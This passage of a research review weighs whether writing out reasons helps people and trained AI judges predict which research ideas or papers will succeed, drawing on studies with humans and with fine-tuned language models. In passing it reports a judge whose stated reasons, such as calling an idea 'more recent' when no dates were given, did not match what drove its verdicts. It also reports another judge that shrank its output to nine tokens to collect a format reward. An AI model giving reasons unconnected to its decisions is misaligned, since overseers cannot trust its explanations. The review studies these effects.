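Justifying is closest to what a foundation asks of its reviewers, and it helped about half as much as conceptualizing. But the experiments that used different prompts also used different students and materials, so the prompts may not explain the difference. The gain was also larger when students studied a text (0.79) than when they solved problems (0.48) or studied worked examples (0.36).

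*Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found that prompting students to explain the material to themselves led to small to moderate gains on tests given right after the lesson, including in their ability to apply a procedure to new kinds of problem. The researchers were more cautious about whether the method works reliably in classrooms.

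These students wrote their explanations while learning, not while taking the test. The explanations changed what they learned, as auxiliary targets do for a model that later outputs only a label. The jam tasters and the witnesses wrote about the case itself before judging it. The two sets of findings therefore don't contradict each other. A reviewer could learn a lot from explaining old cases and still judge a new one better without writing anything first.

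### The search for a broad pattern

Writing about a case is not enough to produce the benefit. *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010) compared explaining with describing. Participants studied eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape was an obvious clue that worked 75% of the time. The feet were a perfect clue but harder to spot. Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointed and all the drents' were flat.

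Half of the 150 participants in the first experiment had to explain why each robot might be a glorp or a drent, and the other half had to describe the robot. Both groups typed their answers and had 50 seconds per robot. Those who explained were more likely to discover the rule about feet, and those who described remembered the details of individual robots better. In further experiments, explaining also led to more discoveries than thinking aloud or studying freely.

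The comparison with participants who described the robots controls for most of what words might do in general, such as holding attention or making people spend time on the task. Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining helps because to explain a fact is to show that it is an instance of a general pattern. "It has a blue left side" accurately describes one glorp but doesn't explain why it is a glorp, since only one of the four is blue on the left. "It has pointed feet" is true of all four. Someone who has to explain eight robots will therefore keep looking for a statement that covers all eight, even after noticing the easier clue that covers six.

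The robot and robber experiments also differ in how easily people could name what they saw. Describing the robots, whose colors and shapes have ordinary names, helped people remember them. Describing the robber made people worse at choosing the right face, because a face has few features that a witness could name precisely enough to tell it from seven similar ones. No experiment here directly varied how easy the features were to name, but the results are consistent with the argument that words lose most where the vocabulary is poor.

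Williams and Lombrozo (2013) later found evidence that people who explain use what they already know to judge how widely a pattern holds. An experienced reviewer who explains why a project failed can ask whether the reason would apply to other projects, and part of the benefit of explaining would then come from the reviewer's experience.

### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should do harm when the pattern isn't fully reliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) with 240 people, who learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, Dax and Kez. A Dax was typically built for cold climates, with features such as treads or heavy insulation, and a Kez for warm ones. Each vehicle had its own color, so people could instead memorize that the red one was a Dax and the olive one a Kez.

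For half the participants, the climate rule always worked. For the others, the researchers swapped the climate features of two vehicles in every round, so the rule worked for eight out of ten and only the colors were fully reliable. After each answer, participants learned the correct group and spent seven seconds either explaining aloud why the vehicle might belong to that group or saying whatever they were thinking. They continued until they got all ten right or completed 15 rounds.

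When the rule was reliable, those who explained learned slightly faster, but the difference could easily be chance. When the rule was unreliable, they learned more slowly, and 52% of them never got all ten right, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud.

A test after the training shows how this happened. Participants were given one feature at a time and had to say which group it belonged to. Those who had explained made fewer mistakes about climate features and more mistakes about colors, whether or not the rule had been reliable. Explaining directed them to the shared feature and away from the ones that belonged to a single vehicle, which did no harm when the shared feature was sufficient but a great deal of harm when it was not.

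The second experiment supported the same conclusion using judgments about people. The 164 participants learned whether each of ten fictional individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality followed a pattern, and the name and photograph identified each person. All participants expected to give explanations, but half gave them while studying and half only afterwards. Explaining during study made no difference when the patterns held without exception, but it raised the number of errors by about half a standard deviation when each pattern had two exceptions.

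GPT-4o behaved much as people did on a version of the vehicle task. The same reservation applies to both results, because the broad rule would be the better guide to new vehicles in new colors. Whether ignoring exceptions does harm depends on why they occurred. A reviewer should ignore a project in the foundation's archive that succeeded against the pattern by luck, but ignoring one that succeeded because of a quality the pattern leaves out means missing the next project with that quality too.

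Explaining can also lead people to favor one kind of evidence over another. Williams and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Kuhn and Katz in which students practiced explaining causal claims. Afterwards, the students were more likely to defend such claims by describing a possible mechanism and to ignore data on whether the cause and effect occurred together. A reviewer with this habit might favor a proposal that convincingly explains why its method should work, and overlook that similar methods have usually failed.

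### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

Students and jam tasters had little at stake, but professional forecasters often have to defend their judgments and may be held to account for their reasoning or their accuracy. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither.

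Forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both did better than those who were not accountable. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. But process accountability led forecasters to share knowledge in a form that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for accuracy alone.

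The tournament compared incentives, and forecasters held accountable only for accuracy could still reason in words as much as they liked. It therefore provides evidence about rewarding good reasoning, but little evidence about whether reasoning in words helps. For the foundation, it suggests scoring reviewers on results wherever results eventually arrive, and also having them write down their reasons so colleagues can learn from them. Where no clear result ever arrives, as in much of safety research, the reviewers' reasoning process may be all that anyone can score.

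### What applies to trained models

Some of the harm to people depends on limits that models don't share. The witnesses could not look at the robber again, and most of the jam tasters had to compare tastes from memory. A model judge can have both proposals in its context while it writes and decides. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because written reasoning made GPT-4o worse at matching faces that remained in view.

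Social motives don't apply directly to models either. A student may adjust a rating to match their written reasons because an experimenter will read them. A model has no reputation to protect in that sense, but the text it has written still influences what it writes next. The GPT-4o judge that reasoned before scoring put almost all its probability on one score. Such a result can look like a person's wish to be consistent, though the cause is different.

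The preference for broad patterns is more likely to carry over to models, because it seems to come from what counts as an explanation and not from human memory or manners. Most explanations in the human text that models learn from appeal to general rules. But the students in these experiments came up with their own explanations, while many of the models with auxiliary targets learned to reproduce explanations that someone else had written. The students are more like judges that write their own critiques and receive a reward when the verdict is right.

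None of these experiments imposed a language bottleneck. The witness who wrote a description still had a memory of the face, the jam taster still had some memory of the jam, and the student who explained a robot could still see it. Restricting people to words therefore can't have caused either the harm or the benefit.

A test of restriction in people would need two participants for each case, one to study the proposals and write an assessment, and another to choose between the proposals from the assessment alone. The foundation could run this test on old proposals whose results its reviewers don't know, and compare the readers' choices with those the writers made after writing. If the readers chose successful proposals more often, that would be evidence that withholding the proposals from them had helped. This would hold only if the readers were no more expert than the writers, and if a second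 opinion from someone who saw the full proposals did not help as much.

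## Direct tests on predicting which research will succeed

Researchers have tested the foundation's task directly. They take pairs of research ideas with known results, hide the results, and ask a judge which idea did better. They have trained some judges on verdicts alone and others to reason in writing first, so we can compare the two kinds on pairs like those in their training and on pairs from other sources.

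### The task and how to score it

Wen and colleagues drew each pair of ideas from a single conference paper. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks, with at least three benchmarks per pair. A language model wrote a description of each idea without the results. The researchers used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, their main model.

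All the judges therefore work from case descriptions, whether or not they write anything themselves. A judge that reasons before its verdict can still see both descriptions, so these experiments don't test a strict language bottleneck.

Language models often favor an idea because of its position in the prompt. To correct for this, the researchers ask the model to compare each pair of ideas twice, swapping their order, and count the prediction as correct only if the model picks the winner both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score about 25%. One that always picks the first idea would score zero, and one that always picks the idea whose name comes first alphabetically would score about 50%. A model with no ability to predict the winner can therefore score anywhere from zero to about 50%, depending on how often it picks the same idea in both orders.

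### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

GPT-4.1 could also use summaries of related papers that a search system had found. Wen and colleagues trained it in several ways:

| Training of GPT-4.1 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| Labels only | 77.0% |
| Its own reasoning, chosen at random | 48.0% |
| Its own reasoning, chosen by a language model | 47.8% |

To produce the reasoning, GPT-4.1 wrote several arguments about each training pair. The researchers discarded those that reached the wrong verdict and trained the model on one of the rest. They suspect that this failed because GPT-4.1 performed close to chance on the task, so its arguments were often unsound even when the verdict was right.

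For example, suppose a model knows the answer to 10% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It reaches the right verdict on 55% of pairs, including 45% by luck. More than 80% of the arguments that survive the filter would then defend a correct verdict without good reasons. Training on labels alone avoids this problem because a label is correct whether or not anyone can explain it.

The same training raised the score of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so labels alone were not enough to make it predict well. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more about recent research. If so, the labels mainly taught GPT-4.1 to apply what it had already learned from text.

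The way related papers were summarized also affected the score. On 600 test pairs, an untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without any related papers, 38.8% with their abstracts, and 53.0% with summaries another model wrote from the full papers with the question in mind. The abstracts left out details such as comparisons with particular methods, and they made the judge favor older ideas. A case description can evidently help or hurt judgment, depending on what its writer was asked to look for.

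### How well experts did

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it and writing a rationale. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The label-only judge, which had to be right in both orders to score, was right on 29 (64.4%).

With so few pairs, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors, but the experts still did no better than a coin toss. They agreed with the majority verdict on their own pairs 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people each tossed a coin. Taking the most accurate researcher on each topic raised the score to 60.0%, but that selection used the same 45 pairs. Every expert wrote a rationale, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have done better without one.

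The label-only judge also correctly predicted 21 of 33 results for unpublished ideas, some written by people and some by an AI system. Each idea had taken more than 100 hours to implement on average. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, so a judge might also score well just by favoring new ideas or favoring existing methods.

### A judge that loses at home and wins elsewhere

Mule and colleagues come closest to testing the regularization argument. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language-processing benchmarks and held back 869 for testing. Unlike Wen and colleagues, they asked about one benchmark at a time, so the same idea can win one comparison and lose another. When they checked the test descriptions against the original papers, about 4% were incomplete and 8% contained errors, which they corrected or removed.

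The researchers trained one version of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only to output the label. They trained others first on written arguments and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, using two related methods, DAPO and Dr. GRPO. The arguments came either from papers that explained why one method had beaten another, which yielded only 170 pairs, or from GPT-5.

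The table gives scores on the familiar test pairs, on 705 pairs from other fields, and on 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues supplied.

| Training | Familiar pairs | Other fields | Wen's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Paper arguments, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Paper arguments, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5's arguments, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |
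| DAPO without any arguments | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |

GPT-5 itself, without training on the task, scored 61.1% on the familiar pairs and 46.0% on the other fields.

The Dr. GRPO judge lost almost six points on familiar pairs and gained three to four points on both unfamiliar sets, which looks like successful regularization. But its reasoning had shrunk during training, often to superficial remarks. For example, the reason given for a verdict might be that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

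The judge trained on paper arguments and then with DAPO kept writing coherent reasoning. It did slightly better than the label-only judge on other fields but slightly worse on Wen's pairs. If reasoning in words had produced the Dr. GRPO judge's gain, the DAPO judge, which reasoned more fully, should have gained at least as much.

GPT-5's arguments also led to coherent reasoning, but that judge did worse than the label-only one on every set. This is evidence against the idea that rationales fail only when a near-chance model writes them. GPT-5 was right on 64% of the pairs for which it wrote arguments, and the researchers kept only the arguments for correct answers. But GPT-5 would be right on about 64% if it knew the answers to 29% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, and in that case more than half of the arguments they kept would be for lucky guesses.

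### How much of the difference could be chance

A rough standard error for a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of pairs. This gives about 1.9 points for the 705 pairs from other fields and 1.1 points for the 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues. The difference between two judges' scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large if we treat the scores as independent.

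| Compared with the label-only judge | Other fields | Wen's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO judge | +3.4 (standard error 2.7) | +4.1 (standard error 1.6) |
| DAPO judge with coherent reasoning | +2.7 (standard error 2.7) | −1.6 (standard error 1.6) |

Only the Dr. GRPO judge's gain on Wen's pairs is clearly larger than chance would explain. The coherent judge's results are compatible with no difference.

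These standard errors are approximate. Both judges saw the same pairs, which usually makes a comparison more precise. But the 705 pairs come from only 46 leaderboards, about 15 pairs each, which makes the comparison less precise. Six methods are enough to form 15 pairs, with each method in five of them, so a judge that misunderstands one method can get five pairs wrong. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs.

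The scores on other fields also don't separate accuracy from consistency. A score of 45.7% could come from a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders on 90% of pairs and is right on 51% of those, barely above chance, or from one that is consistent on only 60% of pairs but right on 76% of those. On familiar pairs, the trained judges were consistent more than 85% of the time. If they were as consistent in other fields, they were all close to chance there, and a gain of three points could come from greater consistency alone.

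Much of the Dr. GRPO judge's lead on other fields also comes from a few unusual pairs. In 51 of the 705 pairs, the leaderboard ranked the ideas one way and the metric in question ranked them the other way. The Dr. GRPO judge got 31 of these right and the label-only judge got 17, a difference of 14 pairs out of an overall lead of 24. On the other 654 pairs, the Dr. GRPO judge led by 1.5 percentage points.

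One subset contains only papers from 2025, to guard against a model having already read the results. The coherent judge got 30 of these 52 pairs right, only two more than the label-only judge and the Dr. GRPO judge, which got 28 each. GPT-5 got 25.

### Reliance on length and date

If written reasoning makes a judge rely less on accidental patterns, the judge's accuracy should depend less on features such as the length of a description. Mule and colleagues split the familiar test pairs by whether the longer or shorter description won, and by whether the newer or older idea won.

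| Judge | Longer won | Shorter won | Newer won | Older won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.5% | 75.8% | 84.9% | 69.7% |
| Paper arguments, then DAPO | 77.4% | 64.7% | 78.2% | 60.5% |
| Paper arguments, then Dr. GRPO | 73.8% | 69.0% | 76.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5's arguments, then DAPO | 72.7% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 78.9% |

The judge that wrote coherent reasoning relied more on length than the label-only judge did. It was 13 points less accurate when the shorter description won than when the longer one won, while the gap for the label-only judge was three points. The coherent judge can't have learned this preference from the training labels, since longer and shorter descriptions won almost equally often. Perhaps a longer description gives a judge more merits to write about.

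The newer idea won in 57% of the training pairs and the older idea in 18%, and the rest paired ideas from the same year. The label-only judge and the coherent judge both did much worse when the older idea won. The Dr. GRPO judge did only slightly worse, even though it was the one that called its choices "more recent", so its stated reason probably had little to do with its verdicts.

It isn't clear that a good judge should ignore the date, because newer methods often improve on older ones.

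Wen and colleagues ran a broader check on their label-only judge. A language model compared small groups of ideas that the judge had preferred or rejected and suggested features that distinguished them, such as a more specialized method. Across the 289 features tested, the judge's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The judge thus still relied somewhat on features that people can name, although the pairs in the second case may also have been harder, which would explain part of the drop. The researchers didn't run this check on the judges that had learned from reasoning, so the two kinds of judge can't be compared on this measure.

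### Reinforcement learning without text

Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for the reasoning judges, so the training method could explain the differences just as well as the writing. To separate the two, the researchers would have to use reinforcement learning to train another judge that may output only "A" or "B".

The judge in the last row of the main table comes close to this by accident. It was trained with reinforcement learning without first training on any arguments, and late in training it stopped reasoning. Its output fell to nine tokens, just enough to give a verdict and earn the reward for using the required format. When the researchers penalized short answers, it repeated three or four sentences before the verdict. They don't make clear which version they scored, but they describe neither as producing coherent reasoning.

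That judge scored 65.9% on Wen's pairs, 2.5 points (about one and a half standard errors) higher than the label-only judge and four points higher than the judge with coherent reasoning. On this set, reinforcement learning was associated with higher scores when there was little or no real reasoning, and coherent reasoning was associated with lower scores.

Reinforcement learning could act as regularization even without words, because a judge trained this way would learn fewer flukes from the archive. The model tries each pair four times and learns from the differences in reward among its attempts. Suppose a weak method won a comparison because of unusually good tuning, and the model gives that outcome a 5% chance. There is then an 81% chance that all four attempts are wrong. In that case they all get the same reward for the verdict, so the model learns nothing about the verdict from that pair.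 In label-only training, by contrast, a surprising label produces the largest correction.

Nobody has tested this explanation on research ideas, and it wouldn't explain why the coherent judge did worse on Wen's pairs than the nearly silent one. But it does show why we can't credit a gain on unfamiliar data to reasoning just because the judge was supposed to reason. Single-token reward models, which don't write critiques, had already shown a similar reversal.

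### Predicting citations

A research idea can succeed by working in experiments or by influencing other researchers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges to predict influence, measured by citations. They collected 720,341 training pairs of papers from the same subfield and about the same time, with one paper in each pair clearly more cited than the other. The judges read the titles, abstracts and dates, wrote out their reasoning, and received a reward for picking the more cited paper.

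The table gives results for their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, scored with the same order-swapping rule.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

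The judge's skill carried over to later papers and to other measures of success. It scored high on peer review partly because the test was easy, since the researchers paired papers from the top tenth of the ratings with papers from the bottom tenth. The biology result is based on 160 pairs, and a smaller judge improved by only five pairs there.

Tong and colleagues also trained judges on computer science alone. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge then gained 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, about a third as much as when its training included those fields. An older 32-billion-parameter model did almost as well after training on computer science alone as after training on all fields, scoring 79.1% and 79.4% respectively in physics.

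Fame doesn't seem to explain these results. In one test, both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. In another, both papers covered similar topics. Training still raised the scores of the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points.

This is the best evidence so far that a judge that writes out its reasoning can learn something general about which research does well. But the researchers compared their judges only with untrained models, and neither their main experiments nor their appendices on training and evaluation describe a judge trained on labels alone. Such a judge might have transferred just as well, so the results can't show that the reasoning was responsible.

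#### Why citations are a different target

A judge that predicts citations may not help much in predicting experimental results. Citations depend on how many people work on a topic and how soon they need the method. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly chose a paper on optimization algorithms because such methods stay relevant longer than methods for producing training data. That is a sensible reason to expect more influence, but it doesn't help predict which method would score higher on a benchmark.

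The judges also read different material. Wen et al. and Mule et al. removed results from their descriptions. Abstracts usually report results, so a judge predicting citations can already see whether the experiment worked. The foundation's proposals have no results yet.

Untrained models predict citations more accurately than leaderboard results. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main citation test, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the leaderboard pairs. The models and pairs differ, but the gap fits the idea that text contains more information about what researchers find interesting than about what will work. If so, a written argument should also help more with predicting citations, because the people who decide what to cite have often read similar arguments. No study has tested this by training both kinds of judge on both targets.

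### Labels alone on seven kinds of impact

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, by contrast, trained judges only on labels. Their 215,928 pairs cover 19 fields and seven kinds of impact: citations, awards, patents, media attention, and the popularity of code, datasets and models. The judges had to answer with one fixed sentence and no explanation. Each pair appeared in only one order, so guessing scores 50%.

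A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 58.9% before training and 68.5% after. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model with no training on the task, averaged 64.2%. The trained model did best on awards, at 83.7%, and worst on code, at 62.6%, where o4-mini scored higher.

Training on several kinds of impact helped. Separate Qwen3 judges, each trained and tested on one kind, averaged 63.2%, about five points less than the judge trained on all seven. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the separate judges averaged 54.2% and the combined judge 66.4%. The combined judges also had more training pairs, which may account for some of the gain. Still, training on patents or downloads can apparently help a judge predict other kinds of success, even if it writes no explanations. Zhu and colleagues didn't exclude a whole kind of impact or a whole field from training, so they didn't test transfer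 as Tong and colleagues did.

Comparing the two studies directly doesn't give reliable evidence about reasoning, even though both trained small Qwen3 models. Tong and colleagues' reasoning judge reached 77.3% on citations, and Zhu and colleagues' label-only judge reached 69.9%. But Tong and colleagues had 720,341 training pairs, while Zhu and colleagues had about 43,000 citation pairs in total and trained on only some of them. The studies also differ in scoring rule, minimum citation gap and fields.

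Some of these verdicts may also come from memory. Before training, the models averaged 73.7% on Nobel Prize papers and 60.6% on best-paper awards. If a model's pretraining data included many accounts of a discovery, it could recall the prize instead of predicting it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is therefore not purely a test of forecasting.

### Reasons and the writing of proposals

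Written reasoning might also help a model propose good research, which is a different skill from choosing between finished proposals. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, trained models to write a proposal from a research question and up to five earlier papers. They made the training proposals by having a language model rewrite papers that were published later as plans.

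Some models learned to write the proposal directly, while others learned to write one block of reasoning first, about gaps in earlier work and ideas worth borrowing. In a stepwise version, the model reasoned before writing the hypothesis, again before the method, and again before the experiments. To score a proposal, the researchers found the ten most similar papers from the following year and had a language model rate how closely each one matched the proposal. The score is the highest of those ratings, shown here out of 100.

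| Training | Llama 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.0 |
| Proposal only | 64.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| One block of reasoning, then proposal | 65.0 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| Stepwise reasoning | 65.3 | 66.5 | 69.7 |

Training on stepwise reasoning produced the highest scores for all three models, but it beat direct training by about one point on the two smaller models and 4.6 points on the largest. It didn't improve every part of the proposal. The Llama model's experimental plans scored 54.6 after direct training and 51.9 after stepwise training.

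The comparison can't isolate the effect of working in words. A stronger model had written the reasoning used in the stepwise training, so that training added knowledge as well as structure. It also gave the models more text to learn from. Even the direct version worked in words, because it had to write a complete proposal.

A high score means that a proposal resembles something researchers later published, so a good idea that nobody pursued would score badly, and a fashionable one could score well even if it failed to replicate. As a check, experts compared 60 of the stepwise model's proposals with plans based on real papers. They preferred each kind 25 times, with ten ties. They preferred the stepwise proposals to those of an untrained model, but did not compare them with proposals from a directly trained model, so the check doesn't show what the reasoning contributed.

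### Learning from past experiments kept as text

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues tried another way of using an archive. They gave a language model records of past experiments and asked it to predict how much a new change, such as a different learning rate or a new mix of training data, would improve an AI system. The 2,653 records covered nine research settings, and producing them took more than 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

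The researchers use the term reusable "research knowledge" for the records themselves, converted to text and placed in the prompt. Each record describes the setting, the change and the measured gain. Nobody distilled the records into rules, so the model could consult every detail, and the text served as a storage format rather than a bottleneck.

Accuracy here means the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains. With records from the same setting, Claude Opus 5's average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 across five settings. With records only from other settings, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73 across five language-model pretraining settings. The records also helped the model choose which experiments to run. When it could pick three of 16 candidates, records from other settings halved the average gain it lost by missing the best one, although they made its choice slightly worse in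 one of the five settings.

Simple statistical methods received the same records. One of them predicts the result of a change from the most similar past changes. It did fairly well within a single setting, but with records from other settings its average correlation was 0.36, lower than the language model's with no records. For example, a variant of an optimizer called Muon had usually helped in other settings, so this method predicted a gain in a setting called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made results worse. The language model correctly predicted the decline even without records, presumably because it took into account what the existing recipe contained.

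This is a good argument for describing experiments in words that a pretrained model can interpret, but not for condensing the lessons into a few sentences. To test whether condensing helps, Wang, Liu and colleagues could ask a model to write a page of rules from the same records, then compare predictions from that page with predictions from all the records. If the predictions from the page were more accurate in new settings, leaving out the details would have helped.

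They did compare the effect of records of what had worked before with that of additional reasoning. In one setting, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Adding the records at the lowest effort increased it much more, to 0.89. Across 13 language models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them. The experiment had no condition in which the model answered without any reasoning, so it doesn't show whether some reasoning is better than none.
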